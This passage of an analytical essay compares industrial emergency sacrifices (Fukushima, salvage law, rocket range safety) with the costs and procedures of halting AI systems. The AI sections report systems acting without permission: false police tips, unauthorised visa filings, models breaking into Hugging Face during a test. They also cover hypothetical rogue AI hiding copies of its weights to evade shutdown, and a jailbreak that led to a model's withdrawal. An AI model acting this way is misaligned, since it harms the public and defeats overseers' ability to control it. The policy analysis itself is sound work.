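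The rule is less definite about who decides. Each operator must set out its chain of command and rank the deputies who would replace a missing commander, but that chain could still include head office. Ujita (2015), in *Resilience Engineering, High Reliability Organization, and Risk Literacy*, argues that decisions on site should take priority and that organisations need a system that lets people break orders in an emergency. His main example, Yoshida's refusal to stop the seawater injection, supports the first proposal better than the second, because there would have been no order to break if the decision had been Yoshida's alone.

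Ujita also blames the delay in venting on the time spent getting permission. At Unit 1, however, permission came hours before the crews could open a valve, so full authority on site would have saved little time.

TEPCO now runs a reactor under the new rules at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant on Japan's other coast. The regulator cleared Units 6 and 7 there in December 2017, but the company still needed the local governor's approval, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that TEPCO restarted Unit 6 in 2026 after installing filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions. A filter makes venting a smaller sacrifice because it holds back much of the radioactive material. In August 2022 TEPCO also received permission for a backup facility from which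 staff could lower the reactor's pressure, inject water and cool the containment.

The regulator had to judge an applicant, TEPCO, that had caused the accident that led to the rules. It concluded in 2017 that it had no reason to find TEPCO technically incapable, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. It also had the company write its commitments from the review into the plant's safety rules. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *東京電力ホールディングス株式会社柏崎刈羽原子力発電所 発電用原子炉施設保安規定の審査状況について* (2020) explains that this lets the regulator enforce them through review and inspection. TEPCO had earlier set up a committee of outside experts to advise its board on reform, according to its *福島第一原子力発電所事故の教訓と主な対策* (2017).

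No Japanese crew has yet had to use these arrangements in a severe accident, so the main evidence for them is that they would have removed known obstacles in 2011. They could also weaken over time. The Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* warns that memories of an accident tend to fade within about ten years, after which people return to their old habits.

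The United States has had a more direct rule since 1983. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x), a company running a nuclear plant may depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and there is no obvious way to give adequate or equivalent protection within the licence. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure first. A senior operator is on shift at the plant, so nobody has to call the regulator or the company's president for approval. The company must report the departure to the NRC within an hour.

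This rule removes one reason to wait, the fear of breaking the law. An operator who thought a limit on cooling was endangering the core could exceed it and explain afterwards. But the operator first has to realise that the limit is doing harm, and the rule doesn't protect them from an employer who later thinks the sacrifice was wasteful.

Giving someone on site the authority to act also fails when that person misreads the situation. The operators at Three Mile Island misread the state of the reactor and cut the emergency cooling, which they could do without anyone's permission.

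### Authority for an outsider

The person closest to the danger usually works for the asset's owner, which creates a conflict of interest. Britain avoids this at sea by giving the final decision to an official, the Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention. The government created the post in 1999, after the tanker Sea Empress ran aground at the entrance to Milford Haven, Wales, in February 1996. The ship lost about 72,000 tonnes of crude oil, most of it in the days after the grounding, while salvors were trying to bring the ship under control. Lord Donaldson, a retired judge who reviewed the arrangements, recommended putting one person in charge and keeping ministers out of the operation.

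The representative normally lets the owner and the salvors work and monitors them. If he thinks they are neglecting the public interest, he can give orders to the shipowner, captain, salvors or harbour authority, or take over the operation. As a last resort, he can have the ship sunk. Ministers may dismiss him, but they are not supposed to overrule him during an operation. An owner can claim compensation for unreasonable damage, which gives some protection against an official who sacrifices other people's ships too readily.

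He used these powers in January 2007, when a storm in the English Channel cracked the hull of the container ship MSC Napoli. Tugs were taking it to Portland when its condition worsened, so the representative had it run aground off Branscombe, in Devon, before it could break up in deeper water. Salvors then pumped out most of its fuel oil, although some oil and many containers reached the shore. The decision was probably right, but it was an easy test of the arrangement. The ship was already close to worthless, so its owner had little reason to object, and the main sacrifice was a stretch of protected coast.

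An outsider with no stake in the asset may still want to protect something else. In November 2002 the Spanish authorities ordered the damaged tanker Prestige away from their coast instead of giving it shelter. They had no reason to spare the ship, but they wanted to protect the harbour that would have had to take it in, and officials are reluctant to choose which town gets the oil. The tanker broke in two six days after its first distress call and spilled some 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, much of which came ashore in Spain anyway.

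Outsiders also need good information and a rehearsed role. Kan's office, which had no financial interest in the Fukushima reactors, had neither.

American rocket launches meet these conditions better. At the government's launch ranges, a safety officer who works for the range, not the launch company, can send a signal that destroys a rocket in flight. The officer has live tracking data and trains for this one decision. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, the officer on duty destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying. Debris from a launch at the main American ranges has never killed a member of the public, though the rockets fly out over the ocean and most of the failed ones would have hit nobody anyway.

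### A trigger fixed beforehand

A range safety officer has seconds to act, so engineers make most of the decision before the launch. They draw limits around the planned path, and the officer destroys a rocket that crosses one. If the limits are too close to the path, the officer will destroy working rockets that have only drifted, and if they are too far away, debris may reach people.

An invented example shows how the two risks are connected. Suppose a town lies 20 km to one side of the planned path, and debris can travel 8 km towards it after the rocket breaks up. The limit can then be no farther from the path than 12 km minus the distance the rocket moves towards the town between crossing the limit and breaking up. Suppose also that the sideways deviation of sound rockets is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 km.

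| Drift before break-up | Farthest safe limit | Sound rockets that cross it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 8 km from the path | 1 in 32,000 |
| 6 km | 6 km | 1 in 740 |
| 8 km | 4 km | 1 in 44 |

The town is equally safe in all three rows, but with the slowest response the officer destroys more than 700 times as many sound rockets as with the fastest, because the officer has to act on much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reactor crew that can start injecting seawater within minutes can wait longer for a power cable than a crew that needs three hours to lay the hoses.

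SpaceX has shortened the response by flying its Falcon 9 since 2017 with an onboard computer that compares the rocket's position with the limits and destroys it without waiting for an officer. The destruct equipment can still cause a delay. When SpaceX first launched its much larger Starship, in April 2023, the destruct system fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

A false alarm can also lead to the destruction of an asset that could have been saved. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket left French Guiana about 20 degrees off its planned heading and passed closer to the coast than it should have. Nobody destroyed it, and both of its satellites eventually reached their intended orbits.

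Launch engineers also plan for losing track of the rocket. They calculate the shortest time in which a rocket in normal flight could begin to endanger the public. If the officers go that long without tracking data, they must destroy the rocket, even though it may be flying normally. The managers of the Tartan and Claymore platforms had no such rule and kept pumping after they lost contact with Piper Alpha.

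Kashiwazaki-Kariwa has triggers of this kind. TEPCO's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所 原子炉施設保安規定 変更比較表*, a 2020 draft of changes to the plant's safety rules, lists what operators should do as the gauge pressure in the containment rises.

| Containment pressure (kPa) | Action |
|---|---|
| 98 | Spray water into the containment if the pressure keeps rising |
| 180 | Lower the reactor's pressure rapidly |
| 279 | Spray the containment and fill the reactor with water |
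| 310 (maximum working pressure) | Ask the emergency headquarters for its judgement, and vent |
| 990 | None; the containment's steel begins to yield |

The rupture disk on the filtered vent bursts at 100 kPa, so it should not hold back the gas as the disk at Fukushima's Unit 2 did. Operators who lower the reactor's pressure rapidly may ignore the usual limit on its cooling rate, so in this case protecting the core takes priority over protecting the vessel. They must normally have pumps running first so that water can go in as soon as the pressure falls.

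The draft also has a rule for when to distrust the water gauge. Above a certain containment temperature, which depends on the reactor pressure, the reading is unreliable, so operators must treat the water level as unknown and pump in water until the pressure indicates that the reactor is full. At Unit 1 in 2011, a rule like this might have stopped the staff from believing that water still covered the fuel, although they had no means of filling the reactor that evening.

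One step in the table is not fully automatic, because at 310 kPa the operators consult the emergency headquarters, which could still lead to an argument. TEPCO's procedure for a complete loss of mains power sets the same pressure for venting and does not mention consultation. Some room for judgement is sensible in a reactor, where pressure may take hours to build and the evacuation may be unfinished, but a reluctant manager could use each exception to justify delay.

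### Sharing the loss

Merchants solved a version of this problem in antiquity. Under the maritime rule of general average, when a captain throws cargo overboard to save a ship in danger, the owners of everything saved compensate the owner of the lost cargo. The rule applies when someone deliberately and reasonably makes an extraordinary sacrifice to save the ship and cargo from a shared danger.

Suppose a ship worth 60 is carrying two cargoes, one worth 30 and one worth 10. In a storm the captain throws the smaller cargo overboard, and the rest arrives safely. The loss is 10 out of a total of 100, so each owner bears 10% of the value he had at risk.

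| Property | Value at risk | Share of the loss | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 60 | 6 | Pays 6 |
| Larger cargo | 30 | 3 | Pays 3 |
| Smaller cargo, thrown overboard | 10 | 1 | Receives 9 |

The owner of the lost cargo also bears a share of the loss. If he received the full 10, he alone would lose nothing, and he might be glad to have his goods thrown overboard.

Sharing the loss changes which sacrifice the captain prefers. Suppose he could also save the ship by cutting away rigging worth 5. Without sharing, the shipowner who employs him would lose 5 if the rigging went and nothing if the cargo went. With sharing, the shipowner bears 60% of any loss, which is 3 for the rigging and 6 for the cargo. All three owners now want the captain to choose the sacrifice that destroys the least value.

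The same idea could correct an operator's reluctance to ruin a reactor. In the earlier example, the operator's threshold for waiting was 3% an hour and the public's was 0.3%. Suppose a fund paid nine-tenths of the reactor's value if the operator deliberately sacrificed it, and nothing if a disaster destroyed it. The operator's threshold would fall to about 0.28%, because it would bear a similar fraction of the losses from a sacrifice and from a disaster. The state might find this cheap compared with the cost of Fukushima. But the fund would have to value the reactor at the moment of sacrifice, or an owner could collect a large payment for a reactor that had already melted down.

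General average has worked for centuries partly because it leaves many people out. It divides losses among the owners of the ship and cargo, and the modern rules exclude damage from pollution, so people on the coast get nothing from it. It also pays only if the sacrifice succeeds, since a ship that sinks anyway leaves nothing to collect from. Even then, experts can take years to settle the shares. When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, its owner declared general average, and cargo owners had to provide security before they could collect their goods. A captain can act before the shares are settled, but an operator short of cash might doubt that the money would come.

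### Practising the loss

People can still carry on when they have the authority to stop, know exactly when they should and won't be punished for it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and circle round if the aircraft is not steady at the right speed and height by a set point, and many promise not to punish them for doing so. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, which studies aviation accidents, found that crews went on to land after about 97% of unsteady approaches. Most of those landings were safe, which presumably taught the crews that they could ignore the rule.

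Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that developed in the 2000s, treats sacrifice as something organisations have to practise. David Woods, one of its founders, uses "sacrifice judgement" for a decision to give up production temporarily because people may be getting too close to danger. He argues that a company that never gives up production needlessly is probably taking too much risk. Kitamura's *Reframing of Nuclear Safety Logic on the Basis of Resilience Engineering* applies the field's ideas to Fukushima. One of its principles is that operators should avoid a catastrophe even if that means giving up their original goals and the system's normal function. Another is to study successes as well as failures, which would include the timely sacrifices that accident inquiries miss.

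The waiting rule shows why Woods is right to expect needless sacrifices. With a 30% chance of repair each hour and a 0.3% chance of disaster, a crew that kept waiting would get its repair first about 99 times in 100. The average losses from acting and from waiting are equal at that point, so acting is reasonable, even though about 99 of every 100 such sacrifices would turn out to be unnecessary. Managers will therefore notice that a company that disciplines them for needless sacrifices is mostly punishing sound decisions.

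Drills can help prepare staff to sacrifice a reactor if some of them end with the trainee ruining it and the instructor approving. Ujita thinks senior managers need the practice more than operators do. He finds that on-site training worked in 2011, while headquarters and the government handled the emergency badly. He recommends exercises in which managers assign responsibilities, judge how serious an event is and switch from everyday to emergency working. Nobody has measured whether such drills lead to earlier sacrifices in real accidents, which are too rare to provide much data. Drills also leave out the hardest part of the decision, because everyone taking part knows that no real reactor will be lost.

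### Liability as a further remedy

A government can also leave the decision to the company and make it pay for the harm if it waits too long. The great advantage is that the company usually knows more about its own machines than any official does.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that in October 2026 strict liability was gaining support as a way to control the risks of advanced AI. He compares it to the law on dangerous animals. In many places, a tiger's owner is liable for any injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took. The comparison appeals to people who worry that nobody can show exactly what a careful developer should have done, because even developers cannot fully explain how their systems behave.

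Kahn sets the debate against a series of incidents in which AI systems acted without permission. Anthropic, an AI company, disclosed that one of its systems tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete and the tip went into a spam filter, so neither did much damage. Strict liability would have cost the company almost nothing in these cases because it penalises harm, even though a near miss can be just as good a warning.

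Kahn notes three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot monitor how people use it or recall it, so it may not dare to publish if it must pay for whatever they do. Similarly, a company that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do their work itself. How serious these effects would be depends on how the law divides responsibility between developers and users.

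The best-supported objection is that the remedy might not work. Shavell's argument about companies that cannot pay applies to any developer whose systems could do more damage than the company is worth. Japan had already tried the remedy. By March 2011 its nuclear operators had been strictly liable, without limit, for about fifty years, yet TEPCO still had no compressor ready to open a vent.

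## What an AI emergency would require giving up

An AI developer can usually stop a system without ruining it. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. The developer can save a copy of the weights, switch the model off and load them again later. It can therefore choose suspension, which means stopping a system's training or use while keeping everything needed to restart it. TEPCO could not keep a reactor fit for restart once seawater was in it.

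Suspension still costs money, and in some emergencies it would not be enough.

### The measures, from mildest to most destructive

| Measure | What is lost | For how long | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Time on the chips, and a little recent work | Until training resumes | The developer |
| Withdraw one model | Its revenue, and the work customers did with it | Until access returns or customers switch | The developer and its customers |
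| Withdraw every model | All revenue from the service | Until access returns, though some customers may not | The developer and its customers |
| Disconnect or power down a data centre | Everything the site runs | Until the site restarts | The developer, the site's owner and its other users |
| Erase the weights | The trained model, if no copy survives | Until the developer trains a replacement | The developer and its customers |
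| Destroy the chips | The hardware and anything else it could have run | Until manufacturers replace it | The hardware's owner and users |
| Shut down networks or power over a wide area | Communications, deliveries and medical care | Days or more, and any deaths are permanent | The public |

This order reflects how much each measure destroys, which doesn't always match how much it harms the public. Few people would notice if a developer erased a little-used model, but cutting power for a day to a data centre that hospitals rely on could be dangerous.

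Developers give up little by pausing a training run. They save copies of the weights as they go, so they lose at most the work done since the last copy. The chips sit idle unless there is something else to run on them, and the next model arrives later.

How disruptive it is to withdraw a model depends on what customers can use instead. When US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable its two newest models in June 2026, its older ones kept running (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to block or reroute any software that called the two models and to record any substitutes they used. It noted that sales platforms and coding tools might also be calling them, so a company could depend on a model it had never bought directly.

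A developer can withdraw a model from customers and still use it for its own research. If the danger comes from the model itself rather than from customers' misuse, the company gives up revenue while much of the risk remains. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists suspending internal access as well as public access.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems that run only in data centres. But shutting down a data centre can cause wider losses than a developer withdrawing a model, because the data centre may also serve companies unconnected to the emergency.

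Erasing the weights is the nearest equivalent to flooding a reactor. The developer still has the code, data and chips, so it can train a similar model if it is willing to pay for the training again. Anyone who can cut power to the chips has little reason to destroy them. Destroying them is more likely to appeal to a government that fears a data centre in another country. Barnett and colleagues describe a proposal for states to deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage.

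The last row of the table covers a system that has copied itself onto personal computers. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut such a system down. They suggest research into switching off parts of the electrical grid and into weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer, a researcher at the American research institute RAND, assessed using a high-altitude nuclear explosion to create such a pulse. He found its effect on AI systems highly uncertain, partly because some equipment is shielded. The damage to infrastructure and the risk of nuclear war would make such an explosion highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

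### Why a stopped model is safer than a stopped reactor

The Fukushima crews needed seawater because the reactors kept producing decay heat after they had shut down. A model, by contrast, stops completely when its chips lose power. If the developer knows where every copy is running, halting them all is enough, and the developer mainly loses time.

The asset value A in the waiting rule is therefore much smaller for suspending a model than for sacrificing a reactor. TEPCO would have lost whatever the reactor was still worth, whereas a developer that suspends a model for a day over a false alarm loses one day of its use. A much smaller chance of disaster therefore justifies suspending the model.

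*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching off works for a model on known machines, but notes that this assumes someone can notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a worse hazard. The activity may instead involve several systems in different organisations, and people may already have acted on the systems' output. A copy running elsewhere would have much the same effect as decay heat, because the danger would continue after the original had stopped.

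Suspended models also lose value faster than most machines. A reactor's owner can sell the same electricity after a year's shutdown, but competitors may overtake a model that is suspended for that long. A long suspension could cost the developer most of the model's value, even if the weights remained intact.

### What a full halt would cost OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That is roughly $137 million a day, so if the company withdrew every model for 30 days, it would lose about $4.1 billion in revenue.

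Annualised revenue is an informal measure that scales up a short period's sales to a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that the company combines money from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. A halt would stop usage charges at once, but many subscribers would already have paid for the month, so OpenAI would lose little from them in a day unless they cancelled or wanted refunds. The $137 million figure is therefore probably too high for a very short halt.

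OpenAI could afford a long halt. Forlini reports that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, or about $123 million a day. If a halt removed all of its revenue and none of its costs, OpenAI would use up about $260 million a day, and the $130 billion would last about 500 days, assuming the company could spend all of it. Investors might lose patience much sooner, since OpenAI was already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

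The daily figure also leaves out what customers would lose. People generally pay for a service because it is worth more to them than its price. Suppose OpenAI's customers get $3 of value for every $1 they spend. In a day without the service, they would lose $411 million of value and save $137 million in fees. Their net loss would be $274 million, twice OpenAI's own loss. It would be smaller if they could switch to another company's model.

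But if customers can switch easily, the developer risks losing more. Forlini attributes OpenAI's flat revenue partly to the poor reception of its latest model, and reports that a new Google model is taking market share. If a halt permanently drove away 5% of OpenAI's business, the company would lose $2.5 billion a year, as much as it would earn in 18 days. Lost customers could therefore account for most of the damage from a one-day halt.

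Investors may react too. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that government restrictions like those in June could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). After the June suspension, the forecaster FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected disclosing the risk to cause more delay than losing customers would. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in what Landymore calls the biggest such sale of all time, so the suspension did not delay the sale past that date, though it may still have harmed the company. Customers might also judge a developer more harshly if it halted a model because of a fault it had found itself.

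### What the response plans say about costly measures

Researchers began publishing detailed plans for AI emergencies in 2025. Most deal with loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control. The plans generally acknowledge that stopping such a system could be very expensive, but they give less guidance on when the expense is justified.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers prepare "rapid and flexible" ways of containing a system, write down how a warning moves up the organisation, and practise their response. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. This is a reason to act early,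 even though the evidence is likely to be weakest then.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, sort incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. The mildest, called deviations, cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. In "bounded" loss of control, containment is possible but could come "at great cost". "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Measures that require large sacrifices therefore matter most in the bounded cases, since they are unnecessary for a deviation and can't help in a strict loss of control.

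Their playbook recommends emergency plans that are easy to put into effect and giving each AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. Limiting permissions would make a later halt less likely and less disruptive. If a system never controlled a power grid, for example, operators can switch it off without affecting the grid. But Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push companies and governments towards using AI in more critical work.

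Zhang and colleagues follow the four phases of China's emergency system, which run from prevention to recovery. In the response phase, the developer would restrict or suspend the dangerous model, and companies that rent out computing power could cut off the hardware it needs to spread. The paper is mostly about the earlier phases, though, and they compare their focus more to making buildings fire-resistant than to adding fire escapes. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. They also cite Jonas Schuett's argument that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially because pausing development is so expensive.

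*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) goes furthest in matching responses to the losses they would cause. It sorts responses into three classes and distinguishes AI systems that are working against people from accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene.

| Class | Against a hostile system | In an accident |
|---|---|---|
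| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches; steps that need human approval |
| 1 | Cutting networks; denying the system computing power | Emergency shutdown orders; splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

Class 0 affects one data centre at most. Class 1 can shut down whole regions of a cloud computing service. Class 2 could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to be permanently disempowered.

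The two columns also differ in how long the loss lasts. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. Against a hostile system, each measure has to stay in place until people are confident that the threat is gone, because the system might have hidden copies of its weights on other people's devices, ready to restart when the restrictions end. Nobody could say at the outset how long such a halt would last or how large the loss would be.

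Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage needed to trigger a measure should be about as large as the damage the measure would do. This would prevent a government from cutting off a country's power over a nuisance. But if officials apply the rule to damage that has already happened, they will act too late against anything that grows quickly. Suppose an incident has done $10 million of damage, the total doubles every day, and a shutdown would cost $1 billion. After seven days the damage passes the threshold, at $1.28 billion, and the government still has to pay for the shutdown. Acting on the first day would have avoided almost all of the damage, but it would have wasted $1 billion if the incident had been about to end by itself. Officials should instead compare the cost of the shutdown with the further harm it is likely to prevent.

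### Whether leaders would act sooner if shutdowns did less harm

Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm it causes will be manageable. He therefore wants governments to prepare for a shutdown by securing supplies of food and medicine and building backup power, which he thinks would indirectly reduce the risk from AI by making leaders less afraid to act. He limits the claim to hostile systems, since circuit breakers trip without authorisation.

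The argument makes sense, but he offers no data for it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the best available test, a set of exercises that RAND ran in 2025. Fifty people, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, took part in four sessions. They played senior US officials advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread around the world.

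The players worried about collateral harm from the emergency measures they wanted. They expected large social and economic effects and asked for estimates of them. This fits Gruetzemacher's claim, since people who ask how much harm a measure will do presumably intend to take the answer into account.

However, they also had reasons to hesitate that better food supplies would not remove. In every session they questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They also disagreed about what to do before they knew who was behind the attack, because the best response to China could rule out the best response to a rogue AI. They were more willing to isolate data centres that might be compromised, which they considered worth doing whoever was responsible. The prospect of further attacks also made them favour aggressive action, even if disruptive.

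The exercises can't show whether people would order a shutdown more readily if it did less harm. Smith and colleagues did not design them to compare a harmful shutdown with a milder one, and none of the players stood to lose anything real. The industrial cases suggest that having little to lose makes people readier to shut down, but isn't always enough. The managers of the Tartan and Claymore platforms would have lost little by stopping their oil, yet they waited for orders from shore.

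Governments may also fail to make the preparations that Gruetzemacher recommends. Mengesha, at the University of Amsterdam, argues that too little is spent on such preparations because they benefit everyone a little while the cost falls on a few. Gruetzemacher calls them politically tractable, but also writes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. A company or government can more easily reduce the harm from the milder emergency measures, for example by keeping an older model ready to take over.

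### How well the industrial analogy fits

The best reason to expect less reluctance over AI is that a shutdown can be reversed. The official who called seawater wasteful was objecting to permanent corrosion, and that objection doesn't apply to switching off a model for an afternoon. Colonial Pipeline's supervisor, who also expected to be able to restart, stopped the whole system without knowing whether the hackers could reach its controls. A developer that has kept a model's weights can likewise shut it down before knowing whether a warning is correct.

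Competition discourages AI developers from pausing. A developer might permanently lose customers after a week's outage, which a power station usually would not. A company that pauses alone also lets its rivals catch up, and the danger may remain if they are building similar systems. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when its safety measures were inadequate, and Zhang and colleagues report that it gave collective action problems of this kind as the reason. A rule that stopped every developer at once would prevent much of the competitive loss but leave customers without a substitute.

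Customers who depend on a model also have reasons to resist a halt. The US Department of War said that three months after dropping Anthropic, it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models (Fortune, 2026). Up to a third may therefore still have depended on them, even though the department was eager to leave. The department was not responding to an emergency and might have moved faster in one. But if a hospital or an army needs months to replace a model, its managers will have good reason to ask for more time, and stopping the model, like continuing to run it, will cause some real harm.

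The evidence of danger is also likely to be less certain than it was at Fukushima. Yoshida's gauges misled him, but engineers agreed that a reactor without cooling would melt. According to Somani and colleagues, there is no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. A manager who wants to keep a service running can therefore question almost any warning in good faith. This problem is partly offset because a short suspension does little harm, so the developer can stop the model while it investigates.

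A halt is harder to sustain when it can be reversed. Once seawater was in Unit 1, TEPCO had little financial reason to reverse its decision. A suspended model, by contrast, could be earning money again within hours, so its developer would have to decide every day whether to keep it switched off. At OpenAI's scale, each day would cost about $137 million.

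## How AI developers and governments have halted systems so far

In 2026 the US government forced one AI developer to withdraw two models, and developers themselves paused training, postponed it or held back a release. The developers lost time and some sales. In these cases, nobody erased a valuable model or wrecked a data centre to stop harm in progress.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

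Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. That Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

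Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call, users had lost access to Fable.

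The Commerce Department's export controls formally barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders cannot check its exact terms.

This is the only halt of the year in which someone asked a developer to withdraw a product from paying customers, and the developer did not do so until the law required it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic's side disputes how much warning and explanation it received, but not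 that the models stayed available until the order came.

Money is one possible reason for the refusal, but the reason Amodei gave was that the danger was small. Anthropic wrote in its statement that the technique mostly amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws. Anthropic tested this over the next two weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but her view agrees with the test results.

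If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, keeping Fable running did little harm. But Anthropic had not finished its tests on 12 June, and it could have suspended the model for a weekend while it ran them. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause or a fix would have prevented the episode. Anthropic's best answer is that pausing for every jailbreak would mean reacting to too many false alarms. It expects people to keep finding narrow jailbreaks in every company's models, so a developer that withdrew a model each time would rarely have one on sale.

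The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. This restored access to the models, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that it returned the market to where it had been, but some harmful effects lasted longer. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests than before. Politicians abroad concluded that they should depend less on American AI. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline.

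The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Customers lose less when a government restricts a model before they rely on it.

### A simulated emergency in Washington

The June order worked quickly because one company controlled both models and could switch them off. In the RAND exercises of 2025, players advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that no company could switch off.

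Each of the four sessions lasted two hours and required no preparation. A facilitator played the national security adviser and led the players through two rounds, one before and one after they learned that AI agents were behind the attack. By the second round, the agents had begun taking over factories. Notetakers recorded the discussion, and RAND's analysts later identified the questions that the players' decisions had depended on.

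In every session, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and disconnect critical infrastructure before the agents could reach it, but they were less sure how to do it. Smith and colleagues report that players asked for a list of what to unplug, and asked which systems were most at risk and whether the government could shut down only those. The players doubted the government could do this without help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines.

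Some players proposed building physical shutdown switches into such machines, since an AI agent might disable a software switch. In two sessions, the idea raised worries about security and civil rights. Once the players knew AI agents were responsible, they brainstormed ways to attack them, from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care to make a shutdown less harmful.

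In two sessions, some players argued that civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots and vehicles. Others answered that civilians could destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery. In every session, at least some players wanted AI research to continue through the crisis because they expected to need AI to defend against AI.

Unlike the headquarters official at TEPCO, none of these officials and analysts is reported as wanting to spare a system because it was valuable. However, a group that wants to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but has no way to do so, must either shut down far too much or wait. In a real emergency, that choice could cause a long delay even if everyone in the group accepted the losses.

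### Pauses in training

Developers have been more willing to stop work that customers never see. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then let them resume one by one under tighter controls.

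OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

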